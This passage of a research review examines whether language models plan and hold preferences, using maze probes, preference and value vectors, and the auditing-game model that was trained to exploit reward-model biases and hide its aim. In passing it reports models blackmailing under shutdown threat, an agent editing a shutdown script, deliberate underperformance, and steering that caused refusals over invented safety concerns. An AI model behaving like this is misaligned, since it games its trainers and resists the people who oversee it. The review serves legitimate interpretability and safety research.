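The quality of a rhyming line is hard to measure, so it is hard to check whether a language model judges its lines before writing them. Moves in a maze are easier to score because each one either shortens the way to the goal or doesn't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, uses mazes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

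The model receives the grid as text, with symbols for walls, open floor, its own position and the goal. It is prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It writes its reasoning, answers "up", "down", "left" or "right", and then receives the updated grid. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and have six densities of wall, from open rooms to mazes without loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

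The researchers compared the agent's moves with the best ones, which they found using A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were among the best available, and on the largest, 78.7% were. In open rooms, all of its moves were, but this is poor evidence of planning because always stepping towards the goal works there. In the mazes, the share fell to 66.6%, and in a corridor, choosing at random between going forward and going back would be right half the time.

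### Rotated grids and a useless key

An agent that had memorised particular layouts, or that favoured one side of the grid, should do worse when the layout changes. The researchers reflected the grids, rotated them by 90°, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. This counts against memorisation and a bias towards one side, but it doesn't rule out a simple rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way", which works equally well on a rotated grid.

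Another set of grids contained a key. In some, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch the key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. However, the prompt included the rule that the agent had to collect the key before opening a door, and advice to go to the key first if a door was in the way. The agent may have followed these instructions without working out for itself that it needed the key.

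The researchers then removed the door and left the key. This made the key useless, much as closing the shop would make the lever machine's coins useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wasteful, but 75% of those went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, though the paper doesn't report how often it took the same path when no key was there.

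Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal doesn't always override this association. If so, the agent goes to the key out of habit. But it may instead have valued the key for its own sake, or wrongly predicted that it would need the key, since the prompt still discussed doors. It left the key alone in most runs, so the goal usually outweighs whatever draws it there. A further test could state in the prompt that touching a key ends the game in failure. If the agent still walked to keys, it would be acting out of habit.

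### The map in the activations

To find out what the model represents, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Each probe receives the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The researchers repeated this for every square to draw the whole map.

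A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly. It nearly always marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it often also marked several squares around them. Its top prediction for each position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It was much worse at identifying walls.

A linear probe reached only 39.1% on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 75.7% for the other probe, and the researchers concluded that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The design of the linear probe makes this doubtful. Its score for a label such as "goal" has the form

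score = **w**·**a** + *u* × row + *v* × column + *b*

Here **a** is the list of activations, which is the same for every square of a given grid, so the term **w**·**a** adds the same amount at every square. The activations can therefore make "goal" more likely across the whole grid but can hardly single out a square. The linear probe in *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has a separate output for each square. On 5-by-5 grids, it classified 96.3% of squares correctly from the same model's activations, while always guessing the most common label at each position would get about 61%.

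### Whether the moves fit the map

If the model's map is wrong, a bad move on the real grid may be a good one on the map. Arghal and colleagues therefore also worked out the best moves on each decoded map:

| Wall density | Moves that are best on the real grid | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that are best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open room) | 100% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
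| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes were good moves on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures come from a poor map, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible for the grids with few walls, but the 57.9% average isn't very impressive, because a random move would fit half the time when the goal lies diagonally across open floor and two of the four moves bring the agent closer. A comparison with randomly altered maps would show how much of the average is due to chance. The real grid also predicts the agent's moves better than the decoded map does at almost every density. If the agent were navigating by the decoded map, we would expect that map to be the better predictor, unless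 the probe decoded it inaccurately.

The researchers suggest that the probe loses information when they limit it to one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidate squares for each, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But with more maps, any move is more likely to fit at least one of them.

### From the layout to the next move

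The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves from activations taken either just before or just after the agent's written reasoning. The decoder predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't use its earlier predictions to work out the later ones.

The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for a random guess. For runs of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, though the decoder got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. As the model reasons, its activations seem to carry less information about the layout and more about the next move.

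The 7.3% is weak evidence of a five-move plan, even though random guessing would achieve only 0.1%, because agents often keep going in the same direction. Suppose, for illustration, that this one repeats its previous move 65% of the time. A decoder that predicted only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and then repeated it would get all five moves right in about 7.4% of cases (0.415 × 0.65⁴). Arghal and colleagues could check this by comparing their decoder with one that receives only the first move and the direction of the goal.

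By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually written down which way it will go, so the improvement for the next move may also come from the decoder detecting that written choice.

### What happened when researchers intervened

Most of this evidence is correlational, but Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both grids. They copied activations from one run to the other at four places: all the symbols of the grid, only the symbols that differed, the end of the prompt, and the end of the reasoning. Patching one layer at a time didn't change the agent's move in any of 456 attempts.

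Patching every layer at once did change the move, but only at the grid's symbols or at the token just before the answer. Neither result is much evidence about planning, because patching every layer at the symbols is almost the same as showing the model another grid, and patching every layer at that last token is close to replacing the answer.

The failure at the end of the prompt is more informative, because probes had decoded the map there. A transformer can still attend to the grid itself at that point, so it may make little use of a copy of the map there. Nobody has reported an experiment on GPT-OSS-20B like those on the Sokoban network, which would move the goal in the model's internal map, or change a route in its plan, and check that the agent's path changed to match.

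Luo and colleagues used 5-by-5 grids in which the agent learns about walls only as it reaches them. They trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict how far from the goal each of the four moves would leave the agent. Before GPT-OSS-20B had written any reasoning, the probe identified the best move in 99.7% of positions, but the model chose that move in only 62.3%. So in more than a third of positions, the model chose a worse move even though its activations contained the information needed for a better one.

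Steering along the probe's direction had little effect. A direction based on how the activations change when a free square in the prompt becomes a wall worked better. The researchers used it to push the model towards whichever move the probe rated best, and the success rate on 100 test grids rose from 58% to 64%. For a small Qwen model, it rose from 14% to 30%. Changes related to distance can therefore influence the choice. But the experiment doesn't establish that the model normally compares distances, because the probe decided which move to favour, and turning a square into a wall changes more inside the model than its estimates of distance.

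### A plan on the page

Unlike the Sokoban and chess networks, GPT-OSS-20B can do some of its planning in writing. It might write that going right leads to a dead end, that going up takes six steps, and that it will therefore go up. Here the model predicts where each move leads and judges the results by the number of steps, a standard that comes from the prompt. If the text also determines the move, the agent is planning, and researchers can read the plan without a probe. But the model might have gone up anyway, in which case the text didn't affect the move.

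Text that looks like a search can be irrelevant to the result. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers trained models to write out a search through a maze before giving the path, but paired each training maze with a search from a different maze. On one set of test mazes, a model trained this way gave a correct path 98% of the time, although none of its written searches were valid. A model trained to give only the path did equally well on those mazes, so solving them didn't require a written search.

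Sometimes a model seems to have decided before it starts to write. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models decided whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or answer without one. Given one case that would end in a tool call and one that wouldn't, a probe applied before the first word of reasoning ranked the tool-call case higher more than 90% of the time. Steering towards a tool call often changed the decision, and the model then justified the new decision in its reasoning. One model, asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, correctly said it couldn't before steering, but afterwards reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

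But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote out its reasoning, so that text may have caused part of the effect. At the strongest setting on one benchmark, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases where it normally wouldn't. With written reasoning turned off, it did so in 29%. We wouldn't expect such a difference if the text had no effect.

For the model in the grid study, the written reasoning probably matters a good deal. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, could often reverse the answers of older models by steering along a direction they had found before the reasoning began. This barely worked in GPT-OSS-20B. They suspect that the model works out most of its answer in the text, although their method may be unsuited to reasoning models. The difficulty of the task also matters. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026),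 in *Reasoning Theater*, found that two larger models often settle on the answer to an easy recall question long before it shows in their text, but that this happens much less on hard science questions. By analogy, the agent may need its written reasoning in a maze but not in an open room.

The most direct test is to change only the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another. The borrowed text substantially influenced which action the model preferred, though less once the model already strongly favoured one. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

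The timing of an edit also matters. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers edited finished reasoning about log files, changing statements that a file was locked to say it was unlocked. This almost never affected whether the agent moved the file. The agent's conclusion was still there further down, and the agent seems to have acted on that. To change a prediction such as "going right leads to a dead end" in the grid, an experimenter should therefore cut the text off before the model reaches a conclusion, edit the prediction, and let the model continue. If the agent then went right on an unchanged grid, its written prediction would be driving its choice.

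Even this test can underestimate how much the text affects the model's decision, because a model may notice a sentence it wouldn't have written and correct it. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied models in scenarios where they could resort to blackmail. Editing their reasoning by hand had little effect on how often they blackmailed. Replacing a sentence with one the model wrote itself had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence it eliminated the blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, however, had little influence on the decision with either method. If the office agent wrote that it had to survive the shutdown to finish its files, that sentence might be the least reliable part of its explanation.

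## How language models represent what they prefer and how well they are doing

The grid agent's prompt set a clear standard for a good result, which was to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Prompts often set no such standard, so a model that planned against values would have to supply its own. Researchers have looked for these standards by letting models choose freely and by recording what happens inside a model when its work is going well or badly.

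### Turning choices into a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt asked which outcome the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. They then looked for scores, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. In their formula, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers:

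*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%.

Suppose a model picks debugging a program over writing a story 69% of the time, and writing a story over filling in a form 84% of the time. If each option's variance is ½, the square root of any two options' summed variances is 1, so debugging must score 0.5 more than the story, and the story 1 more than the form. The scale then predicts the model will pick debugging over the form Φ(1.5), or 93%, of the time. If the model usually picks the form instead, its preferences are circular and no scale can fit them.

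Mazeika and colleagues found that such scales fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples showed circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A). They also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. Most of their questions were about hypothetical outcomes, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same link between capability and coherence in actual choices.

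A single scale may still be too simple to describe a model's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the grid study, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. Random noise around a single scale could not explain how many such inconsistencies there were or how large they were. A mixture of several scales, with the model using one of them for each choice, often predicted the choices better.

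But the same method found the equivalent of almost five orderings when another model, OLMo 3 7B, compared the populations of American cities, which have only one correct ranking. So several orderings may reflect different ways of guessing rather than different sets of values.

### Liking an option and judging where it leads

As with the maze agents' scores, a good fit shows that a model's choices are orderly, but not that the model predicts and judges outcomes, because utilities would also fit choices made out of habit, like those at the lever machine.

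Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model values a gamble as a planner would, at the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Larger models came closer to this, even when the prompt didn't give the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for the individual candidates. The model may be predicting who might win, or it may have learned to rate the party and its candidates similarly because people write about them in similar terms.

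They also wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings. If a model values a starting situation for what it leads to, that value should again be the average of the endings' values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a start that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 0.7. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better, and the fit was poor when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

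A habit could pass the same test, even though the result looks like planning. If a lever gives a reward of 1 on 70% of presses, the habit's tendency to press it also settles near 0.7. A version of the devaluation test could distinguish planning from habit by changing the value of the ending and checking whether the value of the start changes immediately.

A different test is whether a model will work for an outcome it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt said that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a certain number of lives. Other models judged pairs of texts without seeing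 this promise.

Texts written for an outcome the model ranked high beat those written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they weren't already doing their best. We would expect some improvement if a model cared about the preferred outcome and predicted that better writing would make it more likely.

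Alternatively, the models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may not have connected effort with winning. They didn't ignore the promises completely, because text written when a harmful outcome was promised won only 40.5% of comparisons with text written when no outcome was promised. The worse writing might be deliberate underperformance or a learned response to harmful wording. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the newest frontier models.

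### The preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it chooses in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They looked for an evaluative representation, which encodes how good an option is for the model in its current situation. For example, "good" is an evaluation of ice cream, but "cold" is not. They required the representation to predict the model's choices, change when the model's preferences change, and affect the model's choices when an experimenter alters it.

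Researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, drawn from a set of 6,000 that included maths problems, stories, coding and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict it from activations at the end of the prompt. They call the probe's direction the preference vector. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect match. It stayed above 0.83 on topics that weren't in the probe's training data.

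To test whether the probe had only learned which kinds of task are popular, the researchers trained another probe on a text encoder, a network that turns a passage into numbers representing its content. This second probe was less accurate, especially on new topics, so the chat models' activations contained useful information beyond the subject of the task.

For the second requirement, the researchers changed the models' preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When the prompt said "you adore cheese", the probe gave higher scores to tasks about cheese, and the changes in score closely matched the changes in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a particular subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task about that subject had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks.

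They also gave Gemma an evil persona. A persona is a character that a language model enacts, and the default is a helpful assistant. The evil one was Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added replies that fulfilled them, and applied the probe at the end of each reply. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the score for harmless ones:

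| Probe trained on | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| The text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, harmful tasks scored higher on the preference vector, even though the probe was trained only on the assistant's choices. The text encoder received the same conversations, including the description of Kross, but harmless tasks still scored higher on its probe. This is good evidence that the vector doesn't just represent harmfulness. But the reversal was less general than the table suggests, because the gap only shrank towards zero at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at either position.

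### Steering a choice from 1% to 99%

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the preference vector to the activations for one task's description and subtracting it from those for the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when steered most strongly against it and about 99% of the time when steered most strongly towards it. Steering also worked when only one of the tasks was harmful, whereas random directions of the same strength had no effect. The team chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints matter less than the size of the change.

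The same steering barely changed Qwen's choices, although the probe predicted its preferences better than Gemma's. The pilot test used only ten pairs of tasks, but even much stronger steering had little effect. Qwen routes each token through only some of its components, and the researchers suggest this may make it harder to steer.

Even in Gemma, removing the preference vector left 98–99% of choices unchanged, and removing a random direction usually changed more. The vector can therefore control a choice without being necessary for it. Gemma may store the same preference in several directions, much as several arithmetic rules can support the same answer. Gilg and colleagues also say that removing one of the 5,376 dimensions in Gemma's activations may be too small a change to show what the model depends on.

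In another experiment, the researchers showed Gemma a pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run to the other. Copying them at every layer reversed the choice in 57% of cases. Copying at a single layer worked best around layers 28 to 34, while steering the task descriptions worked mainly in layers 17 to 26. So Gemma seems to rate the tasks in earlier layers and store its choice in slightly later ones, before it writes anything.

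None of this shows why Gemma prefers a task. Steering a task's description is like changing a lever's final score in the lever machine, which would redirect both the planner and the habit. Gemma may prefer debugging because it predicts a working program, or because training strengthened its response to requests for code. The cheese prompt changed the ratings of many tasks at once, as we would expect if Gemma rated them by a shared standard, but the tasks themselves involved cheese. The researchers didn't test whether Gemma would also prefer a dull task that led to cheese.

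The vector also affects more than the choice between two tasks. Steering Gemma strongly along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering the other way made Gemma refuse some ordinary requests because of invented safety concerns. So the vector may partly represent willingness to do what the text asks, which needn't depend on predicting the result.

### What changes with the persona

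If a model's preferences depend on the character it enacts, it is unclear whose standards a probe detects. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma with six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, and an evil character named Kross, and fitted separate utilities for each. They then applied the assistant's probe to the activations under the other personas.

The probe predicted every persona's choices better than the assistant's own utilities did. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146, but the probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's preferences at +0.243. This is still weak, explaining only about 6% of the variation. Steering with the assistant's vector had a much clearer effect. On average, it changed how often the personas chose a task from about 5% to 95%, and it could make the evil persona choose a helpful task.

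So the personas use some of the same mechanisms for preferences but have different preferences. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a single agent beneath the personas with its own preferences, which some researchers suspect exists, and found no clear sign of one. When a probe trained on one persona made errors about another, it erred towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. After they accounted for this, the assistant's preferences didn't match the remaining errors unusually well, and the mathematician's matched them slightly better. This counts against a hidden agent that resembles the assistant, but the test could miss one whose preferences differ from those of every persona in the study.

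Whether personas share a representation of preferences may also depend on how they were created. The team trained a version of Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, so that the character was in its weights as well as in the prompt. The assistant's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's preferences. On a small Llama model, however, a probe did transfer to characters created by training. Whether probes transfer to trained characters matters for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour changes a model's character more broadly.

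A probe trained on the office agent's ordinary conversations might therefore correctly measure the agent's dislike of unfinished files until the agent started playing a different character.

### Whether the current attempt is working

A model may also represent how well it is doing, as a value function does in reinforcement learning. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a guessing game to look for something similar in Qwen3-8B, a small language model.

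In the game, a player has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The only feedback is +1 or −1. After some wrong guesses, the player finds the rule and applies it to the next paragraph. Suppose it writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The attempt is incomplete before the dash and successful after it, so the researchers compared Qwen's activations in the two parts:

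value axis = average activations after the rule is satisfied − average activations before it

The researchers averaged this difference over 300 games covering 50 different rules. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the games in Qwen's style, which let them decide when the player discovered the rule.

In games with new rules, a token from after success scored higher on the axis than one from before it in more than 95% of pairs. But the successful part always comes later in the paragraph, so the axis might have captured a token's position instead of success. Tests outside the game are therefore more informative.

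The researchers gave Qwen hard maths problems and asked whether its answers were correct. Activations along the axis were higher when Qwen replied "yes" than when it replied "no", and this reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect. As Qwen worked on a problem, the activations along the axis fell just before Qwen backtracked with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually". Steering towards high value made Qwen backtrack less and express more confidence, and steering towards low value had the opposite effect. When steered towards high value, Qwen also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments.

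This differs from the value estimate in the Sokoban network, which could not feed back into the layers that built the plan. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a small set of "value neurons" that encode the expected reward from a language model's current state.

### A preferred word in the reply and in the prompt

Jiang and colleagues next used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to change what Qwen preferred. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make one more likely than the other. They trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to choose a particular word from a list, such as "accordion". The versions chose their word 88% of the time on average, up from 27% before training. The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest reading on the value axis rose from 21%, close to chance, to 36.2%.

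The training also affected unrelated work. When asked to use their preferred word in function and variable names, these models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as also happened with steering towards high value. Using an ordinary word had no such effect.

The rise to 36.2% is weak evidence that the axis shows how desirable a word is, because those readings came from the word in the model's own reply, after it had made the choice. In ten of the trained models, the researchers also took the reading for the same word in the user's list, before the model had chosen. In the list, the preferred word had the highest value in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% after. Steering a word in the list towards high value also didn't make the original model choose it more often.

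A different direction, which the researchers call the boundary axis, did behave more like a rating of the options. They built it by comparing the paragraph written after the first +1 with the paragraph that earned the +1. After DPO, the preferred word scored higher on this axis both in the user's list and in the reply. When the researchers steered a word in the list along the axis, the model chose that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%.

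Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the value axis as the model's confidence in its current attempt, and the boundary axis as a more general sense of how good something is. Someone looking for an AI's values could easily confuse the two. A high reading on the value axis while the office agent edited the shutdown script might mean only that the agent was confident in the edit, not that it valued avoiding a shutdown.

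An estimate of success is about a future result, but Qwen may base it on cues in the text, such as messy code, without predicting what will happen. Researchers could check this by keeping a half-written program the same and changing only the problem statement. For example, a slow sorting method works for ten numbers but fails for ten million if the program has one second to run. If the measured estimate fell when the list became longer, Qwen would be taking the result into account. If Qwen then switched methods, but stopped switching when researchers held the estimate at its earlier level, the estimate would be helping to guide its work.

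Even then, an estimate for one attempt wouldn't let Qwen compare two methods before trying them. But it could help Qwen search in writing, by starting one method, dropping it when the estimate falls, and starting another.

### Good and bad zones

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether an internal state can make a model prefer something that has no meaning of its own. For each model, they built a direction for valence (how good or bad a state is) by subtracting the average activations for passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread from those for passages about contentment, flow, relief and serenity.

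The model then "visited" two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers steered it along the valence direction during visits to one zone only. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. It tended to choose the steered zone if the steering had been positive and avoid it if the steering had been negative.

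But steering also changed what the model wrote. A model that had written about terrifying silence in Zone N1 could reject the zone because of those words alone. To separate the effect of the words from that of the steering itself, the researchers used the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier text for the model to use as it writes. They had the model write all the passages without steering, then process the finished text again with steering applied only during the passages about one zone, so that only the cache differed between conditions.

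The researchers measured preference with

margin = ln *P*(steered zone) − ln *P*(other zone)

In one conversation with OLMo-2-32B, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with hidden positive steering. If the two zones were the only possible answers, the probability of choosing the steered zone would have risen from 86% to 97%. On average, stronger positive steering raised the margin further, and negative steering lowered it.

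Several checks support a role for valence. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, so steering didn't just make the zone's name more likely. Random directions generally had smaller effects, as did directions for indoor and outdoor, large and small, and fast and slow in the models where the valence effect was clear. Most models could still repeat the passages accurately, so steering hadn't simply impaired their recall.

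The effect was robust in five of seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Gemma also tended to avoid any zone where the researchers had steered it strongly, regardless of the steering direction.

### Whose experience it was

Berg and Kaiser tested whether the model chooses the better zone because it remembers how it felt there. They rewrote the passages so that a woman called Maya visited the zones instead. Steering the model during her visits changed its own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits did. The steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, Sam, would choose, although Sam had never been to either zone.

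The model seems to treat the valence mostly as a property of the zone. It can prefer a zone it has marked as good without predicting that returning there would put it in a good state.

Training seems to strengthen this preference. The researchers gave the same conversations to four versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The effect of hidden valence was nearly absent in the base model, which was trained only to predict text. It was still small after training on example conversations, and grew to almost its final size during DPO. The valence direction was nearly the same at every stage, so DPO apparently taught the model to use a representation it already had.

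But the base model also barely responded to the visible descriptions of the zones. It may have been bad at making choices in a conversation, so its result doesn't show that hidden valence in particular was useless to it.

In another experiment, OLMo-2-32B had one tool that cleared any steering from its next reply and another that applied steering. It used the clearing tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under random directions. When the second tool applied positive steering, the model didn't use it significantly more often than it did when unsteered.

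The model may have predicted that clearing the steering would improve its state, or negative steering may have made a word like "reset" more likely. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't separate the effect of hidden activations from that of the text the model had written.

### Giving value to a consequence

Berg and Kaiser's method could be part of a better test because it changes the value of something without leaving a visible clue. An experimenter could first make Zone K7 attractive through the KV cache, then offer the model two new buttons and explain what each does. In one version, the left button opens K7 and the right button opens M2. In the other, both zones start open, and the left button locks K7 while the right button locks M2. The model then goes to whichever zone is still open.

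The buttons themselves would never receive any steering, and the left button would appear next to K7 in both versions. The table shows how making K7 attractive should affect the choice of the left button:

| How the model chooses | Left button opens K7 | Left button locks K7 |
|---|---|---|
| It judges the predicted outcomes | More often | Less often |
| It prefers whatever the text mentions with K7 | More often | More often |
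| It likes or dislikes the buttons directly | No change | No change |

The experiment needs the locked doors because the left-hand column alone wouldn't distinguish judging outcomes from a simple association. It should also include longer routes, such as a button that releases a key to a cabinet containing a pass to K7. If the same hidden change in value affected choices correctly along many unfamiliar routes, it would be less plausible that a large set of direct responses explained those choices.

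A preference probe could then show whether the model rates the left button higher when it leads to K7 and lower when it locks K7. To test whether these ratings determine the choice, the experimenter would hold them at their original values while leaving K7 attractive. If the model no longer favoured the button that leads to K7, its choice would depend on a value passed back from the predicted outcome to the action.

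The two methods haven't yet worked well in the same model. The preference vector steers Gemma-3-27B, but hidden valence had no robust effect in that model. OLMo-2-32B responded clearly to hidden valence, so it may be a better starting point. Researchers would first have to find a preference vector in OLMo-2-32B and show that it can change the model's choices.

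## Models trained to misbehave: one underlying aim or many separate habits

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave in many ways at once and then look for a common cause. Because they know what went into the training, they can check their interpretability findings against it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. The objective involved reward models, networks that score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human judges. A chatbot learns to write whatever scores well, so it may learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

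According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later studied the same model, it first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study. The study had supposedly found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why it was doing so.

### The five preferences left out of training

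As training went on, the model acted more and more on the other five preferences, which it would have had no reason to do if it had learned 47 separate habits. One of the five was a preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. No training example rewarded the model for adding such a rhyme, yet in one test it added one about 85% of the time. The model also became more likely to act on new preferences that the researchers described in the prompt.

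The behaviours the model was not trained to show are better evidence of a common cause than any number of trained behaviours would be, because separately learned habits would not include responses to situations absent from training. The model seems to combine a general tendency to do what reward models score highly with separate information about what they score highly.

But the model could have this tendency without predicting a score. It could have learned the rule "do whatever reward models are said to like", which covers all 52 preferences and any new ones. Or it could be playing the character of an AI with the flaws the Oxford study describes.

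It is also unclear whether the model hides its flaws strategically, as it appears to. It may have learned to keep quiet the same way it learned to add chocolate, since one of the listed preferences was against replies that admit to such flaws, and training penalised the model for mentioning them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The model also acted on preferences they had left out of training when they used DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies, but not when they only trained it to imitate the high-scoring replies. So training on the same list of preferences can apparently produce either a general tendency or something closer to a set of habits, depending on the training method.

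Before the Llama model was trained in concealment, it would discuss its behaviour. When a user asked whether it had an internal rule for giving odds as well as percentages, it answered no and attributed the behaviour to patterns in its training data and the biases of reward models. That sounds more like a description of a habit than of an attempt to score well. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds was, so the answer isn't strong evidence either way.

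### Suppressing what the model knew about reward models

Anthropic researchers also traced the original model's circuits and found features for the preferences in the Oxford study. The main feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they gave the model the same questions without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one. This information was apparently tied to the model's role as the assistant.

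The researchers then suppressed these features in a few examples:

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Telling someone who asked about law schools to report crimes to the police | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

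The same features therefore contribute to behaviours that have little else in common. But the chocolate answer got most of its support from features for recipes in general, which didn't depend on the features about reward models. Training seems to have produced both the shared cause and a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. The habit wasn't strong enough to determine the answer by itself in this example, but it might be in others.

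It is also unclear what the suppression removed. These features respond to descriptions of what reward models rate highly, so the model may have lost access to that information, much as subtracting the cheese vector hid the cheese from the mouse. Losing the information would change the behaviour of any system that uses it, whether or not that system wants a high score.

A better test would leave the information in place and change the behaviour's consequences. For example, the prompt could say that the grader will see only the second of two recipes. A model that predicts scores and acts to raise them should put chocolate only in the second recipe, while a model that just follows the rule should put it in both.

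### Who found the objective

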